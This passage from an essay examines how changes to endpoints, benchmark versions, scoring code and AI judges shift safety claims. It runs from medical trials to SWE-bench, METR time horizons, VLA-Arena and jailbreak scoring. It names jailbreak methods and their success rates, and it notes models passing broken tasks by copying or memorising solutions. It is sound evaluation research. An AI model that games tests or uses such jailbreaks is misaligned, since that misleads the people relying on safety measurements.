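Yarahmadi and colleagues show that even an endpoint change made for outside reasons can require a statistical correction. Investigators who check the original endpoint several times during a trial, and stop early if the drug looks good, are more likely to stop when luck has made the drug look better than it is. If they later switch to a related endpoint measured in the same patients, some of that luck carries over, even though nobody chose the new endpoint for its results. In a simulated trial modelled on ACTT-1, the drug needed a standardised score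 above 2.09 on the new endpoint, instead of the usual 1.96. ACTT-1 itself avoided this problem because the switch came before any interim analysis. An AI developer would face the same problem if it stopped testing once an old scoring rule gave a reassuring score, then applied a new rule to the same outputs.

### A looser definition of recovery

The PACE trial compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in 641 British patients. All of them received specialist medical care, and all but one group also had cognitive behavioural therapy, graded exercise, or help pacing their activities to match their limited energy. Everyone knew which treatment each patient was getting, and the main outcomes were the patients' own ratings of their fatigue and physical function.

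The protocol set four conditions for recovery, a secondary outcome. One was a score of at least 85 out of 100 for physical function. In a 2013 article on recovery, the investigators, Peter White and colleagues, lowered this threshold to 60 and relaxed the other three conditions. Because patients could enter the trial with a score of up to 65, someone could get slightly worse and still meet the physical function condition for recovery.

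Under the revised definition, 22% of patients recovered with cognitive behavioural therapy and 22% with graded exercise, compared with 7% who had medical care alone. In 2016, a tribunal ordered Queen Mary University of London to release anonymised data to a patient who had requested them under freedom of information law. Carolyn Wilshire and colleagues then reanalysed the data using the protocol's definition and published the results in the journal *Fatigue*. The recovery rates fell to 7%, 4% and 3%, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

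White and colleagues had disclosed the change in their article, giving as their reason that about half of working-age adults would score below the original threshold of 85. Wilshire and colleagues objected that the population survey behind the new threshold included elderly and ill people. In a 2017 reply, the trial investigators argued that medicine has no agreed definition of recovery and that their definition gave rates closer to those of earlier studies. They also said they had chosen it before analysing recovery.

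That last point offers less protection than it would have in ACTT-1. Staff in an unblinded trial can form an impression of who is improving, and the main results, published in 2011, had already shown better average scores in the therapy and exercise groups. The argument about definitions is stronger, but it supports only the conclusion that more patients in those two groups met the looser standard. It doesn't settle whether meeting that standard should be called recovery, and most people who read "22% recovered" would have had something closer to the original definition in mind.

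### When an endpoint may change

Evans's main consideration is whether the decision to change an endpoint is independent of the trial's own data. He suggests asking where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim data and, most importantly, who is making the decision. Sponsors, investigators and even the monitoring board may be unsuitable because they may know or sense how the trial is going. Pooled results can reveal this, since a very high overall response rate means both groups must be doing fairly well. Evans therefore suggests leaving the decision to an outside committee that has seen none of the data.

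The ACTT-1 switch does well by these tests. The information came from outside the trial, and the people who proposed the change worked on the trial but had seen no results. PACE does much worse because its investigators revised the definition themselves in an unblinded trial.

Evans opposes keeping a useless endpoint. He describes a trial of cholesterol-lowering treatment after heart surgery that began without a primary endpoint. The key measurements came from scans taken five years after patients entered, so the investigators could define the endpoint before seeing any results. He also accepts that investigators in a very large trial may use early data to choose an endpoint, provided they test it only on data collected later.

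Holding to the original endpoint can mean disregarding an apparent benefit. In the Physicians' Health Study, the monitoring board recommended stopping because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths, the primary endpoint, even though it appeared to prevent heart attacks. The US drug regulator declined to approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because that had not been the primary endpoint.

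When investigators change an endpoint, Evans wants them to amend the protocol, the analysis plan and the registry entry, and to explain in the article what prompted the change, who decided on it and what data they had seen. If the trial's own data influenced the decision, Evans also wants them to warn readers that the result needs to be confirmed in another trial.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says articles should report and explain important changes made after a trial began, including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified. One of its model examples is a trial in which the monitoring board noticed, without comparing the groups, that fewer patients were dying than expected. The steering committee then added hospital admissions for heart disease to a second primary endpoint that already included deaths. SPIRIT 2025, the companion guideline for protocols, asks investigators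 to define outcomes in advance and plan how they will communicate important amendments.

Drug regulators are stricter about changes made after investigators learn who received which treatment. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, has stated since 1998 that redefining the primary endpoint at that stage is almost always unacceptable. A later addition requires investigators to specify exactly which treatment effect they want to estimate, but Ying and colleagues note that it gives no guidance on how to define outcomes completely.

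None of this works unless somebody checks. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial in which researchers sent registration details to peer reviewers to try to reduce discrepancies, and found no effect.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer can make most of the same switches, such as promoting a reassuring test to the main one or leaving out a worrying one. "Cyberattack ability" is at least as vague as "CD4 count". In medicine, a guideline alone rarely leads researchers to disclose a switch, and many switches have no obvious motive. A changed test in a system card is therefore a reason to look at the old test, but not proof that the developer was hiding something.

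AI developers can usually repeat a test, which gives them a large advantage over clinical researchers. The ACTT-1 investigators could not measure something new in patients who had already gone home. A developer that still has a model can run the old and new tests on it within days, or re-score stored outputs, and publish both results. It therefore has less excuse than a medical researcher for reporting only the new one. But because tests are so easy to repeat, a developer can also try a dozen versions of one in private and keep the most convenient, which would be very hard to do with a thousand hospital patients.

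Blinding is harder to copy in AI evaluations. In a placebo-controlled trial, staff can watch patients every day without learning whether the drug works, because they do not know who is taking it. Most tests of dangerous capabilities have no comparison group, so anyone who sees the model's answers sees the result. Studies that give some volunteers a model and others only a search engine are an exception, although the volunteers know which they have. For ordinary tests, the nearest equivalent to blinding is Evans's outside committee, whose members would decide on changes without seeing any scores. They would also have to avoid seeing scores from similar earlier models.

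AI developers don't have to enter their tests in a public registry before running them, though some researchers want them to preregister voluntarily. The studies by Chan, Holst and Forbes all depended on dated records of what investigators had planned. Ying and colleagues used language models to compare versions of such records in trial registries, at a cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. The models caught 97% of the changed outcomes, and 95% of the changes they flagged were real. The same method could compare a developer's test plan with its system card, but only if the developer had published a sufficiently detailed plan.

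AI models also change much faster than drugs. Remdesivir was the same molecule throughout ACTT-1, and Evans could reasonably say that endpoint revisions should be uncommon. AI developers replace their models within months and have to revise their criteria often as tests become saturated. Much of the information that prompts a revision will come from their own previous models. In medicine, results from another trial count as outside information, but results from an earlier version of the same model are too closely tied to the current version to count.

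## New versions of benchmarks

Suppose a model solves 350 of a benchmark's 500 items, or 70%. The developer has set a threshold of 75% and announces that the model is below it. Reviewers later find that 50 of the items the model failed are unsolvable and remove them. The same model now scores 78%, or 350 of 450. The announcement was true under the old version of the benchmark but is false under the new one.

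Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on why the developer chose 75%. If the developer meant that a model able to do three quarters of such tasks is dangerous, the corrected score is the better measurement and the old claim was wrong. But experts may have judged that a model solving 375 of the original 500 items would be dangerous. Since no model can solve the 50 broken items, all 375 would have to come from the other 450, so the equivalent threshold on the new version is 375 of 450, or 83%, and the model is still below that. A developer that removes broken items and keeps its percentage may therefore be tightening its threshold unintentionally, while one that raises the percentage to compensate will appear to be loosening it. Outsiders can judge this only if the developer recorded why it chose the original percentage.

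New items can reverse the verdict again. If the developer adds 100 harder items and the model solves 20 of them, its score falls to 370 of 550, or 67%.

The material a tester needs to update an old score depends on how the benchmark was revised. Removing an item requires only a record of which items the model got right. Correcting the answer key requires the model's actual answers, and adding items requires access to the model to run it on the new items.

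### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023, consists of problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before programmers fixed the problem, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix, and doesn't break anything else.

OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the Medium level of "Model Autonomy", then a risk category in its Preparedness Framework. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company reported that the benchmark systematically underestimated what models could do. In one task, a bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test passed only if the new code displayed the exact warning that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

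OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68% of the tasks, which OpenAI acknowledged was probably more than necessary. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The increase might only reflect easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of the tasks in the new version would take a programmer more than an hour, compared with about 22% in the original. OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores rose within these groups too, most clearly among the easier tasks. We would expect this if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

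Anyone who had cited the 16% as evidence of GPT-4o's limited autonomy had therefore relied on a score about half the corrected one. The corrected score doesn't show that GPT-4o had reached the Medium level, because SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of that level and OpenAI also used other tests.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required details the task description never mentioned, such as a particular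 function name. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 418 of 500, or 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to that ceiling. If the record-holder had failed all 82, removing them would raise its score to about 97%. But OpenAI also noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the record-holder had solved 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, its corrected score would be about 89%. The corrected score can't be calculated from the headline score alone.

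Some of GPT-5.2's successes on these tasks seem to be due to contamination. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the real project had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for leaks.

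Faulty tests and contamination have opposite effects on a rule-out claim. An overly strict test marks correct work as wrong, which makes it too easy to conclude that a model lacks an ability. Contamination raises the score, so a contaminated model that still falls below a threshold is probably less capable than its score suggests. The two errors cannot be assumed to cancel out, because their sizes differ from model to model and OpenAI measured neither for any particular score.

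In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249.

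Even the lower count makes the 80.3% hard to interpret. It leaves 531 sound tasks, but the top model had solved about 587, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the 200 broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 26 of the others by guessing well, remembering the solution or cheating. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

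OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so its corrections will mostly raise scores, as happens when a developer rechecks only the answers marked wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, looked for tests that were too lax as well as too strict.

### Which claims the SWE-bench audits affect

OpenAI did not reopen any earlier safety assessment in either announcement, although it acknowledged in the second that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. The most doubtful claims are those that a model lacked some level of autonomy because it scored poorly on the original SWE-bench. Similar claims based on SWE-bench Verified are doubtful to a lesser degree. Claims that one developer's model beat another's by a few points are also doubtful, since the two models may have memorised different solutions.

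It can be unclear which test a published score refers to. On its results page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed" and covers only the 484 tasks it validated on its own systems. In February 2026, the group also significantly upgraded the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts. Such software can affect scores more than the choice of tasks does. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software used.

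### METR's time horizons

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures how long a task AI models can handle. It collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that the model can work alone for two hours.

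*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the changes METR made in January 2026 to its time horizon benchmark, first published in March 2025. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

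METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some because they were no longer available, some because they needed major software changes, and some because they had never been close to the best. For seven of the re-estimated models, the horizons moved as follows:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
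| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A claim that o3's horizon was under two hours would have been right under the old version and wrong by one minute under the new one. But neither version could show whether the claim was true, because METR's 95% confidence interval for o3 ran from 48 to 165 minutes before the change and from 74 to 201 minutes after.

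Progress looked faster because the older models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the best horizon fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth from about 4.6 times a year to 6.9 times. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this only weakly confirms the old trend because METR hadn't re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It used their old values in both calculations, and the earliest models strongly influence the slope.

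METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It also notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds.

Readers can easily mistake a revision like this for news about the models. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the release, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It treats this as a sign that human-level AI may be near. METR's old figures already implied roughly tenfold growth for models released since 2024, and the new figures imply about 17-fold growth.

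The new version didn't stay useful for long. In early March 2026, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and described the test as nearly saturated. An interval that wide could not support a claim that the model's horizon was below, say, 24 hours. According to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations that same month and added a warning in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

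METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November 2026 and presented new evidence about abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A model could look much less impressive in the new results than in the old ones because METR now also tests its judgement.

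Outside researchers have changed METR's calculation while keeping the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data therefore support a claim about the speed of progress much better than a claim that one model is below a fixed number of hours, which is what a capability threshold would need.

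*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. It found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. If so, small changes in a model's success rate can greatly change its horizon within that range, which may be why GPT-4's estimates fell so sharply. METR had thought a similar adjustment was unlikely to move the estimates outside their confidence intervals, though it called the effect unclear in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

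### Bridging old and new versions

Bridging means running the same models on both versions of a test so that readers can compare the scores. The tester first preserves the old version in full, including its scoring rule and supporting software. The tester then chooses several models with a wide range of scores, preferably including every model it has made a safety claim about. It runs them on both versions with the same settings and number of attempts.

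If the tester has changed several things at once, it should also test them separately. METR did this for a few models. For o3, it published horizons for every combination of tasks and software:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vivaria (old software) | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect (new software) | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

On the old tasks, changing the software lowered o3's horizon by 17%, and METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, the old software. On the new tasks, changing the software made almost no difference. Changing the tasks raised the horizon by 23% with the old software and 53% with the new. All of these estimates are uncertain, but most of o3's increase came from changing the tasks. Without the two intermediate measurements, readers would have seen only a rise from 94 to 119 minutes and could not have told which change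 caused it.

The last step is to translate old claims. If the tester has re-run a model, it can report both scores. To translate a threshold, the tester needs to know how old and new scores relate across several models. In the 500-item example, models that failed all 50 broken items and scored 60%, 70% and 80% on the old version would score 67%, 78% and 89% on the new one, so the old threshold of 75% corresponds to about 83%.

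A new version of a benchmark rarely changes every model's score by the same proportion. METR's revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% but that of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11%, so no single conversion factor would work for both. A tester converting a threshold from the old version to the new one could give a range and say that it can't classify models that score within that range.

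### What bridging cannot repair

Testers can't re-run a model after its developer withdraws it. METR ran two older models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, on its new tasks before they were withdrawn, but it had to use the old software. For most models without a new estimate, readers have only the old estimate and what they can infer from similar models. That inference is least reliable for models with unusual strengths, whose safety claims may most need checking.

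A tester can run a contaminated model on a new version of a benchmark but can't undo its training on the old items. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old version and 60% on the new one. The new items may be harder, or the model may have memorised the old ones. A model trained before the old items became public could help to separate these explanations. If its score also drops by 20 points, the new items are probably harder. This works only if such a model is still available and capable enough to get a meaningful score. The comparison would be difficult with SWE-bench, because its tasks come from code that was public before the benchmark existed.

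Testers may also have thrown away the old outputs or kept too little of them. TruthfulQA, a safety benchmark whose original multiple-choice version has 817 questions, shows how much detail they need to keep. It tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a flaw that inflates scores makes models look more truthful than they are.

In January 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question, using only patterns in the answer options. A high score was therefore no longer good evidence that a model knew the truth, although the result doesn't prove that language models were exploiting those patterns. In response, the benchmark's creators released a version with only two options per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They chose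 each wrong answer by hand to express the relevant misconception while resembling the right answer in length and format where possible.

The new version is probably a better test, but its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Random guessing scores 50% with two options and less with four or five. Subtracting the score expected from guessing would not make the results comparable, because a model that rejected four weak wrong answers might still choose one plausible misconception. Evans and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers use TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, as a target in training. Doing so might improve a model's honesty in general or only its answers to this kind of question, and changing the answer options for the same questions would do little to show which.

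Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* offers question-by-question results for 150 models on the original version. Researchers could use these to remove the questions that are easiest to guess and recalculate every model's score, including those of models that can no longer be run. But the table records only whether each answer was correct, not which wrong option the model chose, and stored answers cannot show how a model would have chosen between the two options in the new version.

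## Changes to scoring code, rubrics and judgements

A developer can change a model's score without changing any test items if it marks the same outputs differently. The marker may be a program, another AI model or a group of people, and developers can change or replace any of them between safety claims.

### A robot benchmark that penalised success

VLA-Arena is a benchmark and public leaderboard for vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Each model gets a success rate and a safety cost. The cost goes up when, for example, the robot's gripper touches an obstacle or an object falls over, so a lower cost should mean a safer model. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) found that the benchmark's scoring code also raised a model's cost for completing its tasks.

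The fault was in the check for fallen objects, which compared each object's position with a stored starting position that was often wrong. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the software placed each object at random and saved its position and orientation. It then moved everything to the task's fixed layout without updating the record. The teapots' stored orientations were typically off by 38 to 102 degrees. A second bug put the numbers describing a rotation in the wrong order, which lowered the threshold for a fall from a turn of 28.7 degrees to one of 11.5. In the tasks with static obstacles, the stored positions were about 7 cm too high. The objects settled onto their surfaces as soon as the simulation began, and the code counted any drop of more than 5 cm as a fall.

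Each supposed fall added 10 points to the cost, but the code checked for falls only when the robot completed its task, so no points were added for the same untouched teapot when a robot failed.

To isolate the fault, Jiang used a "null policy", under which the robot never moves and so can't knock anything over. Any falls must then come from the scoring code or the simulation. Jiang checked 5,720 cases across every part of the benchmark that uses the fall check. The old code counted 3,303 as falls, including all 1,950 objects in the static-obstacle tasks and 87% of the teapots. It flagged none of the mugs in the moving-obstacle tasks, because their stored orientations happened to be right.

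In July 2026, the project adopted a revision that replaced the check. The new code counts an object as fallen if it tilts by more than 30 degrees. It flagged none of the 5,720 cases because it ignores the faulty stored positions, which are still there. The contributors labelled the revision a "non-breaking change", which normally means that programs using the code will still run. They did, but their scores were no longer comparable with the old ones, and the contributors did not document the changes to the safety checks.

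Jiang then re-scored identical runs by two models, π₀ and SmolVLA, on the lowest level of the moving-obstacle tasks. Jiang replayed the recorded actions under both versions of the code and accepted a replay only if it reproduced the original run exactly.

| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs | 447 of 500 | 216 of 600 |
| Old code: cost per successful run | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Old code: cost per failed run | 0.3 | 0.4 |
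| **Old code: average cost** | **6.4** | **3.9** |
| New code: cost per successful run | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New code: cost per failed run | 7.0 | 23.7 |
| **New code: average cost** | **1.1** | **15.3** |

The new scoring code moved the gap between π₀ and SmolVLA from 2.44 points to −14.22, so π₀ now appeared safer than SmolVLA instead of more dangerous, although neither robot's behavior had changed. SmolVLA had looked safer under the old code because it failed 64% of the time and failures were barely penalized. Without the penalty for falls, the old gap shrinks to −0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

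Jiang first noticed this reversal while comparing many pairs of models, which can produce a striking result by chance. The figures in the table come from a repeat on new runs, following a plan Jiang had fixed beforehand. Jiang also used the motionless robot to predict three models' penalties for falls on the next level up, given their numbers of successes. The actual penalties were 2% to 7% higher than predicted. This is good evidence that the fault affects other tasks too, although Jiang does not claim that the ranking also reverses there.

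Most entries on the published leaderboard probably contain the error. Another quirk in the old code makes a model's cost on one set of tasks exactly ten times its success rate. 26 of the 30 entries fit this pattern, which is consistent with the old code but doesn't prove that it produced them. Jiang estimates that cost added in error makes up about three quarters of these 26 entries' average published cost on the lowest moving-obstacle level, based on assumptions about which tasks each model completed.

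When Jiang wrote in November 2026, the leaderboard's operators had not re-scored the 26 entries. The standard installation package still contained the old code, as did 14 of the project's 18 public copies. Applying the new rule only to future runs puts scores from two incompatible rules in one ranking, though it can look like the cautious choice. Re-scoring the old runs would be retroactive and much more informative, provided the teams that submitted them kept detailed enough records.

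Jiang does not treat the new code as a validated measure of safety either. Nearly all of the new gap comes from failed runs, which accumulate more contact cost because they last the full 300 steps, while successful runs take about 100. The new code also adds cost to failed runs for objects that are tilted at the end. Run length doesn't explain the whole gap, since SmolVLA's failed runs also have a higher cost per step, and most of the newly counted contacts did move or tilt an obstacle. But the new cost still depends partly on failure, much as the old one depended on success. The tilt rule also would not count a cup as fallen if it dropped to the floor and landed upright.

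Jiang originally planned to ask people whether the runs looked unsafe, but used two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Where the old and new code disagreed, the copies' judgements matched the new code more often than the old. However, the main test of whether the charges matched unsafe behaviour was inconclusive, and two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Jiang therefore accepts neither ranking as a safety ranking, and recommends "version cards" that record which code produced each score.

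### From refusals to useful answers

Researchers can test scoring code with a motionless robot, but a rubric that defines what counts as harmful is harder to check because people can reasonably disagree about the right answer.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it works. Many early studies counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. They found the answers generally vacuous or incoherent.

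Their replacement rubric, StrongREJECT, asks an AI judge whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The judge rates the last two from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If an answer doesn't refuse but is rated 2 for specificity and 1 for convincingness, its score is (0.25 + 0) / 2, or about 0.13. The older method would have counted it as a complete success.

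Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Matching refusal phrases overstated the harmfulness of responses by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to put the less effective jailbreaks first. The correlation was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for HarmBench, an AI judge released at about the same time, so the improvement doesn't depend on StrongREJECT's particular rubric.

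When Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks with the new rubric, most scored well below the figures in the papers that introduced them. One reason is that jailbreaks tend to make models less competent. Souly and colleagues tried them on Dolphin, which has no safety training and answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

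A stricter rubric therefore makes existing models look safer, and whether that is right depends on the developer's claim. An incoherent attempt to explain bomb-making counts against a claim that the model refuses harmful requests, but not against a claim that it does not help attackers. The second claim may also become false sooner, because a more capable model with the same weakness might give a useful answer.

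Despite the lower scores, the three safety-trained models that Souly and colleagues tested were still vulnerable. An attacker who tried all the jailbreaks and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on each model.

### Replacing the judge

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of marker still matters. They tried eight jailbreaks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each, then marked the responses in three ways. They searched for refusal phrases, used a classifier trained on human preferences, and asked the model Qwen3-30B to apply the StrongREJECT rubric. For four of the jailbreaks, the average success rates were:

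| Jailbreak | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| A fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Repeated rewriting by another AI (PAIR) | 91% | 46% | 21% |

Translation was the most effective of the eight jailbreaks according to the first two methods and the least effective according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translated answers from one model and found that 31 just turned the request back into English.

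The third method gave far higher scores than the classifier for persuasion and the fictional scenario, so it is not simply stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses, so they could not tell which method was more accurate. Some jailbreaks also produced several answers per request, and the methods chose among them differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

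A new judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a jailbreak's success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge. Anyone who had used the first scores to claim that Haiku was more resistant would have had to withdraw the claim or defend the rule-based judge.

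Some simple arithmetic shows how a change of judge can move a model across a threshold. Let h be the true share of harmful responses, s the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The judge will report:

reported share = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the developer's limit is 12%. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 13.5% of all responses, so the model fails. A judge that is more cautious about flagging, catching 70% and wrongly flagging 1%, will flag 7.9%, so the model passes. A developer that knows both rates for a judge can calculate the true harmful share, h = (flagged share − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of harmful responses the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. This gives 10% for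 either judge.

A judge's error rates depend on what it is marking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance on jailbreak attempts. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the type of request. The result probably understates the judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals that are easy to mark. But a developer can't safely use error rates measured on one model's ordinary answers to correct another model's score under attack.

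Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. Some attacks generate thousands of responses to a request and keep the one that a judge scores as most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Part of an attack's apparent success may therefore come from selecting responses that the judge misclassified, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this was common.

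Even a routine upgrade of the judge model can change the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced the judge Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the proposals, instructions and pass threshold the same. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successively larger Qwen3 models as judges, and only the step from the smallest to the next size brought a robust improvement. Successive releases of MiniMax, another company's model, brought none. Neither study was about safety tests, but they give little reason to assume that a newer judge is better or always stricter.

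Developers may not know that their judge has changed. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in compressed language models, used a Gemini model to mark 150 answers and then re-mark them a day later. The labels had shifted, although the researchers had changed nothing. When Claude marked the same answers twice, 95.3% of its main decisions matched. The researchers then fixed the version of Gemini and re-marked samples of the earlier answers on a single day, which amounts to bridging between two judges. Without this repeat marking, they could have mistaken a change in the judge for a change in the models being tested.

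A developer can also keep the same judge but change its instructions. To simulate an unannounced change in scoring policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) told the same judge to penalise every error and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. A developer could add such an instruction to a private prompt without anyone outside the company noticing.

### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

For some safety claims, people make the final judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which was then the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on supporting software and tools would probably enable the model to replace such a researcher.

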